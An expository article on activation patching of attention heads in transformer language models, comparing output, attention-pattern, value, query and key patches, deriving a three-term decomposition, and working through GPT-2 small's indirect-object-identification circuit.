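# Activation patching of attention heads: patching the output, the attention pattern, or only the last token

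## Attention heads and activation patching

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs a model on one input, saves some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), and writes them over the corresponding activations while the model processes a second input. If the second answer moves towards the first, the replaced activations carried information that matters for the difference between the two. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that people can follow. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it.

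Much of this work concerns attention heads, which move information between words in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. An experimenter can patch any one of a head's several internal parts, at every word of the prompt or at a single word, and the results can differ. Claims that a particular head accounts for a behaviour usually rest on one of these choices.

### How a head works

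A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its results back in. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. The MLP that follows processes each token separately, so it moves no information between tokens.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the head's computation in a form that many later studies adopt. From the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at token $i$, the head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

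$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Training fixes the three matrices; only the vectors change from prompt to prompt. To find out how much to read from source token $j$ when writing at destination token $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. A softmax then converts the scores for each destination token into positive weights that sum to one:

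$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vector. The table $A$ is the attention pattern, with one row per destination token. In the language models discussed here a token can read only from itself and from earlier tokens, so the weights on later tokens are zero. The head uses each row to mix the value vectors, and this mixture is the head output:

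$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Finally, the output projection matrix $W_O$ maps $z_i$ back to the full width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result at token $i$. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary" at the last token of a sentence, most of what it adds there is what its value matrix extracted from "Mary".

Elhage and colleagues describe two properties of attention heads that make patching them practical. First, heads in the same layer run independently and their contributions add, so an experimenter can replace one head's contribution without disturbing the others in that layer. Second, queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, while values determine what information it moves, so an experimenter can change where the head reads from or what it moves while holding the other fixed.

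### A pair of prompts and three runs

The standard test case in this literature is indirect object identification, a small grammatical task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Take this prompt:

"When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"

The sentence should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Now change the second "John" to "Mary":

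"When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to"

The correct continuation is now "John". The two prompts have the same length, grammar and pair of names, but they differ at one token and in their answers. The first will serve as the clean prompt and the second as the corrupted prompt, although both are ordinary English.

With the prompts in hand, the procedure is short.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
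2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.

To compare heads, the experimenter repeats steps 3 and 4 for each head, which takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair in GPT-2 small. The model recomputes everything downstream of the replacement, so the measured effect includes any resulting changes in later heads and MLPs.

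Because the prompts are closely matched, some parts of the model have nearly the same activations on both, such as whatever registers that the text is English or that a name should come next. Patching between the prompts leaves those parts almost unchanged. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, the experiment can find only the parts of the model that deal with the difference between the prompts. A head that is essential on both will show no effect if its output does not depend on which name appears twice. In this pair, the first nine tokens (counting the comma) are identical, and since no token can read from a later one, the activations at those positions are identical too. Even a patch at "all tokens" can therefore change activations only at the last five, from the third name (the one that differs) onwards.

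### Logit difference and recovery

To measure the movement, the experimenter needs a number. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For the prompts above, the logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{John})$$

A positive value means that "Mary" is the more probable of the two. Across 100,000 prompts of this type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, and GPT-2 small ranked the correct name higher in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name's probability averaged only 49% because the model also assigns probability to words that are not names, which the logit difference ignores.

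Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference over other metrics for two reasons. It isolates the choice between the two names, because a component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, to which heads add their contributions. By contrast, the same contribution can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. They warn that the metric can give a false positive when a patch merely damages the model. The corrupted run heavily favours the wrong name, so such a patch lowers that name's logit and raises the difference. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

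Raw differences are hard to compare between prompts, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, following Wang and colleagues, divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of zero means the patch changed nothing, and one means it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose the clean run gives 3.5 and the corrupted run gives −3.5. A patch that brings the corrupted run up to −1.4 closes 2.1 of the gap of 7, a recovery of 0.3, even though the model would still choose "John". Recovery usually falls between zero and one, but a head that normally works against the correct answer will have a negative value.

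### Two directions

The procedure above copies clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it is the default in what follows. In what they call noising, the experimenter instead copies corrupted activations into the clean run and checks whether the answer breaks. The two are not interchangeable, because denoising tests whether the patched activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour.

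Their example is a toy circuit in which component C activates only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, so the clean-into-corrupted sweep finds only C. Corrupting any one of the three in the clean run breaks the circuit, so the reverse sweep finds them all. If C instead needs only one of A and B, the results reverse. Restoring either is enough, while corrupting either has no effect because the other still activates C. Transformers contain both arrangements, since some heads depend on earlier heads and others duplicate one another. A head that ranks first in one direction may therefore not stand out in the other.

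### What "we patched the head" leaves out

Step 3 of the procedure overwrites an activation at one chosen place. A head has many such places, and three choices are common in the literature. An output patch replaces the head output $z$, and with it everything the head contributes. A pattern patch replaces only the attention pattern, so the head attends to the same tokens as in the clean run but still moves the values of the corrupted run. A last-token-only patch replaces activations only at the final prompt token, where the model predicts the next word. Because "last-token-only" specifies just the position, a full description of the patch must also state which part of the head is replaced.

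TransformerLens, a widely used software library, has standard functions for patching a head's output, query, key, value or pattern separately. Each of the five patches can be applied to all tokens at once or to one token at a time. One helper function runs all five on every head, which gives 720 results for GPT-2 small, whereas a reader would expect 144 from the phrase "we patched each head". The token-by-token helper gives 10,080 results on a 14-token prompt. For the pattern, the library can also patch a single entry, which is the attention weight from one destination token to one source token.

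The meaning of the position index also depends on what is patched. For a query, an output or a row of the attention pattern, it refers to the token where the head writes, whereas for a key or a value it refers to the token the head reads from. Only the last token can read from the last position, so patching a head's value there is a far narrower intervention than patching its output there. In many newer models, groups of heads share keys and values, so patching one head's key can also alter other heads in its group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing $z$, which is still separate for each head, at stated positions.

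Published studies do in fact differ along all these lines. In an early application to heads, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, looked for the source of gender bias in prompts such as "The nurse said that", and what they altered in a head was its attention weights. Zhang and Nanda patched the output of one head at a time, at all positions. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, worked at the last token and replaced a head's output with its average over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, so their replacement activation came from no single clean run. (Their "head output" is the vector after the projection $W_O$. As that matrix is fixed, exchanging the vector before it or after it comes to the same thing.)

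Recent papers still patch attention heads in different ways. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports patching in the clean attention pattern over part of the prompt while leaving the value vectors unchanged. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patches a head's output at all positions, but takes the replacement from a further-trained copy of the model reading the same text. The two runs therefore differ in their weights, whereas they usually differ in their prompts. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, distinguishes a key patch from an output patch on a head. The key patch recomputes only the head's attention scores to the image tokens, using the original query and the other run's keys.

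The phrase "we patched the head" could describe any of these experiments. To understand what an experiment found, a reader also needs to know which activation the experimenters replaced, at which tokens, where the replacement came from and which run received it.

### When one head counts as dominant

The conclusions are also imprecise. A dominant-head explanation is the claim that one head accounts for most of the causal effect behind a behaviour. In this form the claim is hard to refute, because some head has the largest effect in nearly every sweep over heads. Three measurements make it specific enough for an experiment to contradict.

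The first is the head's recovery. "Most" suggests a minimum of 0.5, but the method doesn't require that figure, so whoever makes the claim ought to name a threshold before running the sweep. Having an unusual effect compared with other heads is a much weaker property. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean over all heads, which is a sensible rule for listing candidates. But if 143 heads recover nothing and one recovers 0.1, that one passes easily, even though nine tenths of the effect is unaccounted for.

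Whether one head dominates also depends on its lead over the next-highest head. Recovery scores need not sum to one. When an earlier head acts through a later one, patching either can restore much of the answer, so both may score 0.6. Wang and colleagues describe such a chain in GPT-2 small, where one class of heads in a 26-head circuit writes into the queries of another. A recovery of 0.6 supports a claim of dominance if the next head scores 0.1 but not if it scores 0.55, so readers need both scores to judge the claim.

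The last measurement is whether the head still ranks first when the patch changes from output to pattern, from all tokens to the last one, or from clean-into-corrupted to the reverse. A head can legitimately drop in rank. If it matters because of which tokens it attends to, patching its values should have little effect, and that result helps identify what the head contributes. The claim must then be narrowed from "this head accounts for the behaviour" to something like "this head's choice of source token, at the final position, accounts for most of the difference between these two prompts".

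## What each kind of patch changes, in equations

Some of the disagreement between patches follows from the arithmetic inside a single head, whatever the model or the task. Take one head and one destination token $i$, and write "cl" for the clean run and "co" for the corrupted run. Without a patch, the head's output in the corrupted run is $\sum_j A_{ij}^{\mathrm{co}} v_j^{\mathrm{co}}$. The three common patches turn it into

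$$\begin{aligned}
\text{output patch:}\quad z_i &= \sum_j A_{ij}^{\mathrm{cl}}\, v_j^{\mathrm{cl}}\\
\text{pattern patch:}\quad z_i &= \sum_j A_{ij}^{\mathrm{cl}}\, v_j^{\mathrm{co}}\\
\text{value patch:}\quad z_i &= \sum_j A_{ij}^{\mathrm{co}}\, v_j^{\mathrm{cl}}
\end{aligned}$$

Patching the output replaces the head's output with the vector it produces on the clean prompt. Patching only the pattern or only the values applies one prompt's attention pattern to the other prompt's values, so the result may be a vector that the head produces on neither prompt.

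### The three-term identity

Let $\Delta A_{ij} = A_{ij}^{\mathrm{cl}} - A_{ij}^{\mathrm{co}}$ be the change in an attention weight and $\Delta v_j = v_j^{\mathrm{cl}} - v_j^{\mathrm{co}}$ the change in a value vector. Substitute $A^{\mathrm{co}} + \Delta A$ for the clean pattern and $v^{\mathrm{co}} + \Delta v$ for the clean values, and multiply out. Of the four sums that result, the one without a $\Delta$ is the corrupted output. Subtracting it leaves

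$$z_i^{\mathrm{cl}} - z_i^{\mathrm{co}} = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, v_j^{\mathrm{co}}}_{\text{pattern term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij}^{\mathrm{co}}\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{interaction term}}$$

This holds exactly for changes of any size. A pattern patch changes the head output by the pattern term, a value patch changes it by the value term, and an output patch changes it by the sum of all three terms. Of these three patches, only the output patch includes the interaction term, which is the extra effect of applying the new attention pattern to the new values.

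Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, prove the same identity for edits to a model's stored keys and values. They also write the interaction as a combination of four outputs. With $z(A, v)$ for the output under a given pattern and given values,

$$\text{interaction} = z(A^{\mathrm{cl}}, v^{\mathrm{cl}}) - z(A^{\mathrm{cl}}, v^{\mathrm{co}}) - z(A^{\mathrm{co}}, v^{\mathrm{cl}}) + z(A^{\mathrm{co}}, v^{\mathrm{co}})$$

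An experimenter who has saved a head's pattern and values from the two unpatched runs can compute all four outputs directly, and so can check whether the interaction is large for that head without running the model again.

The identity also explains one way the two patching directions can disagree. Copying the corrupted pattern into the clean run subtracts $\sum_j \Delta A_{ij} v_j^{\mathrm{cl}}$ from the head output, which equals the pattern term plus the interaction term. Copying the corrupted values instead subtracts the value term plus the interaction term. The measured effect of patching either part alone therefore includes the interaction term in this direction but not when patching from clean into corrupted. If a head's pattern seems unimportant in one direction and essential in the other, the interaction term is a natural first thing to check.

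Some authors prefer two terms to three, which they get by folding the interaction into one of the others. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, do this in an unusual setting. They leave the text unchanged, add a vector to the model's hidden state at one of ten candidate tokens, and ask the model which token they altered. They write the resulting change in a head's output as

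$$\Delta z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}^{\mathrm{new}}\, \Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, v_j^{\mathrm{old}}$$

Both versions are exact, but in this one the sum that contains the value change also contains the interaction. In all three models studied, subtracting that sum from a selected group of heads reduced the number of correct answers more than subtracting the attention change on the old values did. This is good evidence that the changed values matter, but weaker evidence that they matter more than the changed attention, because this version counts the whole interaction as part of the values' effect.

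### Worked examples with two source tokens

In this simplified example, a head reads from two source tokens, each value vector is a single number, and a positive output favours the clean answer.

In case (a), only the pattern differs. The head attends with weights (0.9, 0.1) in the clean run and (0.2, 0.8) in the corrupted run, and the values are (1, −1) in both. The clean output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the corrupted output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Patching the clean pattern into the corrupted run restores the output to 0.8, while patching in the clean values leaves it at −0.6.

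In case (b), the weights are (0.9, 0.1) in both runs, but the values are (1, −1) in the clean run and (−1, 1) in the corrupted one. The output falls from 0.8 to −0.8. The pattern patch has no effect because both runs have the same pattern, whereas the value patch restores the output to 0.8.

In case (c), both the weights and the values differ between runs. The weights are (0.9, 0.1) clean and (0.1, 0.9) corrupted, and the values are (1, −1) clean and (−1, 1) corrupted. Both outputs are 0.8 because the head attends mostly to the token with value 1 in each run, so an output patch changes nothing. Patching only the pattern makes the head attend mostly to the token with value −1, and the output drops to 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8.

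In case (d), the weights are again (0.9, 0.1) in the clean run and (0.1, 0.9) in the corrupted run, but the values are (1, 0) in the clean run and (0, 0) in the corrupted run. The relevant content exists only in the clean run, and only the clean pattern attends to it strongly.

| Case | Clean output | Corrupted output | After pattern patch | After value patch | Pattern term | Value term | Interaction term |
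|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) only the pattern differs | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) only the values differ | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| (c) the content changes place and the pattern follows it | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| (d) content and attention are both missing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Case (c) can easily arise by accident, for example when two prompts mention the same two people in opposite orders and a head always attends to "Mary". The head does the same thing on both prompts, so it doesn't contribute to any difference between the answers. A sweep that patches only patterns would still give it a large negative score, which an experimenter could easily misread as a sign that the head works against the answer.

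In case (d), the error is in the opposite direction. The output patch restores the full 0.9, while the pattern patch recovers none of it and the value patch only a ninth. Someone who ran only the pattern and value patches would conclude that the head hardly matters. This case resembles Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit in which a component needs two inputs at once, except that here both inputs belong to the same head.

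### From the head output to the logits

The identity describes the vector $z_i$, but experimenters usually report a change in the logit difference. The output projection is linear, so it does not account for the gap between the two. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) splits the layer's output matrix into one block per head, so that head $h$ contributes $W_O^h z_i^h$ and the layer adds up these contributions. Patching a head before or after the projection therefore changes the sum by the same amount, $W_O^h (z_i^{\mathrm{cl}} - z_i^{\mathrm{co}})$. This holds only if the patch replaces a single head's contribution, because replacing the attention layer's summed output patches all of its heads at once.

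Beyond that point the model is no longer linear. Layer normalisation rescales each residual-stream vector according to its size, MLPs bend their inputs, and later heads pass their scores through a softmax. Let $F$ be the logit difference as a function of this head's output at one token, with everything upstream as in the corrupted run. Write $P$, $V$ and $I$ for the pattern, value and interaction terms. The three patches then produce the effects

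$$F(z + P) - F(z), \qquad F(z + V) - F(z), \qquad F(z + P + V + I) - F(z)$$

If $F$ were linear, the output effect would be the sum of the pattern effect, the value effect, and a contribution from the interaction term $I$. Because $F$ is nonlinear, that sum is only approximate. So when the pattern and value effects don't add up to the output effect, the cause may be the interaction inside the head, the nonlinearity after it, or both.

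Huang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two causes. In two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced the keys, the values or both on short spans of a prompt with those from a matched donor prompt, and measured the change in the difference between two answer logits over 5,120 patched runs. For the joint replacements, they also made two predictions of this change by passing the exact change in head output through a linear approximation of the rest of the model. One prediction added the separate effects of keys and values, and the other also included their interaction. Both used the same linear approximation, so any difference between them had to come from inside the attention layer.

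Including the interaction cut the average error by a factor of more than nine in all six combinations of model, task and layer. At layer 21 of the larger model, on a label-lookup task, the error fell from 0.108 to 0.008. Without it, the sum of the separate effects predicted the result in that layer less accurately than assuming no change. The remaining error reflects the curvature of later layers and grew with the size of the edit, from 0.0002 at a tenth of full strength to 0.008 at full strength.

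Huang and colleagues held the query constant and patched every head in a layer together, so their figures are layer totals. A single head could have a much smaller interaction, or other heads in the layer could cancel its interaction. They also used models from only one family. But the experiment shows that the interaction can be too large to neglect in a trained model, even when the two prompts differ only in a few labels or names.

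### Queries and keys together give the pattern

A head computes its pattern from scores, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, so an experimenter can also intervene one step earlier. A query patch at destination $i$ gives the scores $q_i^{\mathrm{cl}} \cdot k_j^{\mathrm{co}} / \sqrt{d}$, and a key patch gives $q_i^{\mathrm{co}} \cdot k_j^{\mathrm{cl}} / \sqrt{d}$. Patching the query at $i$ together with the keys of every token that $i$ can read, its own included, gives

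$$\frac{q_i^{\mathrm{cl}} \cdot k_j^{\mathrm{cl}}}{\sqrt{d}} = s_{ij}^{\mathrm{cl}} \quad \text{for every } j \le i$$

The softmax then receives the clean scores and returns the clean row of the pattern. The values still come from the corrupted run, so the head output at $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij}^{\mathrm{cl}} v_j^{\mathrm{co}}$, the same as after a pattern patch on that row.

The keys have to be patched at every source token. If the experimenter leaves one out, its score still combines a clean query with a corrupted key, and every other weight in the row shifts too because the softmax normalises the whole row. Later tokens use the same keys, so replacing them throughout the head also changes the rows of other destinations, which then combine clean keys with corrupted queries. Patching all the queries as well removes these hybrid rows and reproduces a pattern patch at all tokens.

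Taken singly, query and key effects need not add up. The scores obey a three-term identity of their own:

$$s_{ij}^{\mathrm{cl}} - s_{ij}^{\mathrm{co}} = \frac{\Delta q_i \cdot k_j^{\mathrm{co}} + q_i^{\mathrm{co}} \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax then adds a further nonlinearity before the head moves any values. Adding the same constant to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax's output, so a query patch can change every score at a token without changing the attention weights there.

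*How VLMs Plan What's Next* shows how patching queries and keys separately differs from patching them together. The model is given a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and has to give the letter inside a named shape. The source and target runs differ in the shape requested, the order of the shapes and the letters. The experiment selected eight heads for their queries and eight for their keys, and patched them at the token that names the shape. Patching only the queries made the target run give the letter that its own image had inside the shape requested in the source run, in 81.0% of cases. Patching only the keys of the image tokens made the model answer from the position that the target's requested shape had in the source image, in 83.1% of cases. Patching both made the target run answer from the panel that the source run would have chosen, in 95.0% of cases. The three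 patches produced three different answers, so neither single patch was a weaker version of the joint one.

As with head outputs, the interaction between queries and keys complicates any claim about which of them matters more. Zou and colleagues split the change in scores into a key part and a query part, and put the interaction into the key part. Gemma-3-12B named the right token in 83.7% of trials on the concept vectors it locates best. This fell to 83.1% when they removed the query part from the selected heads, and to 58.2% when they removed the key part. They note that the interaction is not negligible in this model, where the change in the query is about a quarter as long as the original query. Given the size of the gap, keys probably matter more here, but the experiment does not show how much of the 25-point loss comes from the changed keys alone.

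### Which token the position selects

The equations show what the choice of token means for a single-token patch. Let $n$ be the last token of the prompt.

| Patched only at token $n$ | What changes in the head |
|---|---|
| Output | $z_n$ becomes the clean output |
| Query | every score in row $n$ |
| Pattern row | every weight in row $n$ |
| Key | the score from $n$ to itself, and the rest of row $n$ through the softmax |
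| Value | $z_n$ moves by $A_{nn}^{\mathrm{co}} \Delta v_n$ |

Token $n$ is the last token, so its key and value are used only when it attends to itself. If the head gives that self-attention a weight of 0.02, patching the value at token $n$ changes the head's output there by only 2% of the change in the value vector. A null result from such a patch is therefore almost no evidence about whether the head's values matter.

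To test the values that the last token reads, the experimenter has to name both ends. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* does so by choosing a destination and a set $S$ of source tokens, and changing the head's output at that destination to

$$z_n + \sum_{j \in S} A_{nj}\,(v_j^{\mathrm{new}} - v_j)$$

The attention weights don't change, and only destination $n$ receives the new values. The head's output is linear in the values, so the changes to $z_n$ from separate source tokens add exactly. Changes from patching keys don't, because altering one score rescales the whole row of attention weights.

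The difference between patching a head's output at all tokens and patching it only at the last token $n$ depends on the layer. After the final attention layer, only an MLP, a normalisation and the map to logits remain. Each processes every token separately, so the prediction at $n$ depends only on the residual stream at $n$, and the two output patches in this layer have identical effects on it. The same is true of query and pattern patches, but not of key and value patches, because attention at $n$ still uses the keys and values of earlier tokens.

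In any layer before the last, an all-token patch also changes the residual stream at earlier tokens. Heads in later layers can carry that change to the end of the prompt, so the patch's effect can differ from that of a last-token patch. A head in the next-to-last layer has only one later layer that can do this, while a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has eleven. Zhang and Nanda describe a head in that first layer that acts at the second mention of a name, attends back to the first mention and signals the repetition. Patching this head's output only at the last token leaves the signal at the repeated name unchanged, so a low score from that patch would not be evidence that the head is unimportant.

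### Where the prompts are still the same

Let $m$ be the first position at which the two prompts differ. The two runs have identical activations at every earlier position, so patching there changes nothing.

This has a less obvious consequence for the values. Since $\Delta v_j = 0$ for every $j < m$, the value term and the interaction term reduce to sums over the sources from $m$ onwards:

$$\sum_{j \ge m} A_{ij}^{\mathrm{co}}\, \Delta v_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j \ge m} \Delta A_{ij}\, \Delta v_j$$

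In the John and Mary pair, both names in the opening clause come before the tenth token, where the prompts first differ, so a head's value vectors at those names are the same on both prompts. If a head writes at the last token and reads almost entirely from those two names on both prompts, its value and interaction terms must be close to zero. A pattern patch will then restore nearly all of its output and a value patch almost none, whatever the value vectors contain.

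The choice of prompts determines this outcome. It doesn't show that the head's values are unimportant, because the values the head reads don't differ between the two prompts. An experimenter could vary them by keeping the sentence as it is and replacing "Mary" with "Anna" in the corrupted prompt. If the head attends to the new name as strongly as it did to the old one, the comparison becomes case (b), and the pattern patch should have almost no effect. The same head can therefore appear to have a pure pattern effect or a pure value effect, depending on the pair of prompts.

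### Alignment between the prompts

Pattern patches require prompts whose words line up token by token. A pattern stores attention weights by position, so a weight of 0.9 on the fourth token means "attend to Mary" only if "Mary" is the fourth token in both prompts. If the tokenizer splits a name in two in one prompt but not the other, every later word moves along by one place, so the rows have different lengths and most of the weights refer to the wrong words. The TransformerLens documentation advises using prompts with the same number of tokens. This is necessary for copying a whole pattern, but it does not guarantee that the words line up.

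Position matters for queries and keys in another way, because many current models encode it by rotating these vectors through angles that depend on where the token is. A copied key therefore keeps the rotation from its old position. Huang and colleagues checked that their paired prompts had equal lengths, aligned patched spans and identical tokens outside those spans. Zou and colleagues avoid the problem because their two runs use the same text.

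An output patch at a single token copies one vector, so it needs only one corresponding position in the two prompts, such as the last token of each. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses such patches to move head outputs from a prompt with ten worked examples into a prompt with none. A pattern patch could not do this directly, because most of the tokens that the longer prompt's pattern refers to are missing from the shorter one.

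### Shared keys and values

The equations so far give each head its own keys and values. In newer models that use grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with the other heads in its group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* lists the head counts for its three models. Gemma 2-2B has 8 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values per layer, so two heads share each set. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B have 32 query heads and 8 sets per layer, so four heads share each set.

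For head $h$ in group $g$, the output becomes

$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, v_j^g$$

Each head has its own attention pattern, but the heads in a group share values, which are therefore indexed by group. Replacing $v_j^g$ changes the output of every head in the group that attends to token $j$, and replacing $k_j^g$ changes the attention pattern of every head in the group. Query, pattern and output patches still act on one head at a time.

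TransformerLens can copy the shared keys and values for each query head, so that patching one copy doesn't affect the other heads in the group. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* also isolates a single head, by recomputing only that head's scores with the new keys, or by adding the weighted change in values to only that head's output. Huang and colleagues instead replace the keys and values of all groups in a layer, which is consistent when the question is about the layer.

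Isolating a head this way creates a state the model cannot reach by itself, in which one head uses new keys while the others in its group use the old ones. This is usually the right comparison for measuring what that head contributes. Patching the shared vectors produces a state closer to one the model could reach, but the recovery reflects the combined effect of the whole group. In Llama 3.1-8B, a key patch that recovers 0.6 without isolation supports a claim about a group of four heads, and an experimenter would need query, pattern or output patches to tell which of the four is responsible.

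## Every head compared in a known circuit

In GPT-2 small, each of the 144 heads has its own keys and values, so patching any part of one head doesn't change the other heads in its layer. Wang and colleagues mapped the heads this model uses for indirect object identification, so experimenters can check the results of different patches against that map. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the TransformerLens software library, compares patches to the output, the values and the attention pattern of every head on the same prompts.

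### Eight prompts and three sweeps

The notebook uses four pairs of prompts. One is the John and Mary pair introduced earlier, and the other three have the same form with different names. Each prompt serves once as the clean prompt, with its partner as the corrupted one. The mean logit difference in favour of the clean answer is 3.55 in the clean runs and −3.55 in the corrupted runs, because the corrupted runs use the same eight prompts with the sign of the metric reversed. A recovery of 1 therefore means a change of 7.10 in this difference.

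Running each pair in both directions also removes the effect of a bias in the model's final normalisation, which raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the sentence. The bias favours the right answer on one prompt of the pair and the wrong answer on the other, so it cancels in the average.

Before turning to heads, the notebook patches the whole residual stream at one layer and one token at a time. In the early layers, only the tenth token, the repeated name, matters, and patching there restores almost all of the clean answer. At layers 7 and 8 the information moves to the last token, and after that only a patch at the last token restores the answer. Patching whole attention layers shows the same pattern, with early layers mattering at the repeated name and later ones at the last token.

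The notebook then sweeps over all 144 heads three times, replacing the head output $z$, then the value vectors, then the attention pattern, each time at all tokens. This gives 432 recoveries, each averaged over the eight prompts.

### Three groups of heads

In the notebook, L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero. The heads with large output effects fall into three groups.

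| Group | Heads | Part that matters | Where the head writes | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | pattern | the repeated name | the first copy of that name (L3H0) or the token after it (L5H5, L6H9) |
| Middle | L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | values | the last token | the repeated name |
| Late | L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | pattern | the last token | the name that appears once |

The notebook's summary also lists a fourth middle head, L7H3. The output sweep detects all three groups but can't show how they differ. The early and late heads have almost no effect in the value sweep, and the middle heads have almost none in the pattern sweep. The groups are hard to see in a heatmap of value effects but separate clearly in a scatter plot of value effects against output effects. The notebook then sorts the ten heads with the largest output effects, positive or negative, into early (layers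 0 to 6), middle (7 and 8) and late (9 to 11) groups to inspect their attention patterns.

Two of the late heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to the correct name, as L9H9 does, but lower its logit. L10H7's direct contribution alone multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven. In the corrupted run, each of these heads attends to "John" and suppresses it, which raises the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John". Patching in the head's clean output suppresses "Mary" instead, so its recovery is negative. Ranking heads only by positive recovery would put both heads at the bottom, even though they matter for the behaviour.

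According to the TransformerLens notebook, a head's value effect and pattern effect add up to roughly its output effect. The three-term identity suggests that this happens because the prompt pair changes patterns and values at different tokens. The interaction term is large only if the attention weight and the value vector both change at the same source token. For the early and late heads, the weights change mainly on tokens in the first clause, where the value vectors are identical in the two runs. For the middle heads, the value vector changes at the repeated name, but the weight on that token hardly changes because they attend to it on both prompts. Huang and colleagues, who used other prompts and patched whole layers, found an interaction too large to ignore.

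### Which patch misses which head

L3H0, an early head, attends from the second "John" to the first on the clean prompt, and from the second "Mary" to the first on the corrupted prompt. Patching the pattern restores its signal. Patching values at all tokens leaves the signal almost unchanged, because each first mention has the same value vector in both runs. A patch at the last token does not capture this head's effect, because L3H0 writes the relevant signal four tokens earlier. At the last token, "to", a head that attends to earlier copies of the current word would probably attend to the "to" in "went to", which comes before the prompts differ.

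L8H6, from the middle group, attends from the last token to the repeated name on both prompts. By layer 8, the residual stream at that name contains the early heads' signal about which name has occurred before, so the value vector there differs between the runs while the attention weight on it stays much the same. L8H6's effect therefore shows up when the experimenter patches the value at the repeated name, but not when they patch the attention pattern. Patching the value at the last token has little effect because L8H6 attends mainly to other positions.

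L9H9 attends from the last token to "Mary" on the clean prompt and to "John" on the corrupted one. A value patch doesn't detect it, for the same reason it doesn't detect L3H0, but a pattern patch does, even at the last token alone. Patching only its query at the last token should work nearly as well, because the keys in the first clause are identical in both runs and the clean query therefore gives exactly the clean scores for both names there.

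| Patch | L3H0 | L8H6 | L9H9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, all tokens | finds it | finds it | finds it |
| Pattern, all tokens | finds it | misses it | finds it |
| Values, all tokens | misses it | finds it | misses it |
| Output, last token | misses it | finds it | finds it |
| Pattern row, last token | misses it | misses it | finds it |
| Value, last token | misses it | misses it | misses it |

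The first three rows come from the notebook's sweeps. The last three are predictions based on where each head reads and writes, because the notebook patches individual heads only at all tokens. Nanda, who also wrote the notebook, supports this reading of the circuit in *Attribution Patching*, reporting that every head in the circuit acts mainly at one source token and one destination token.

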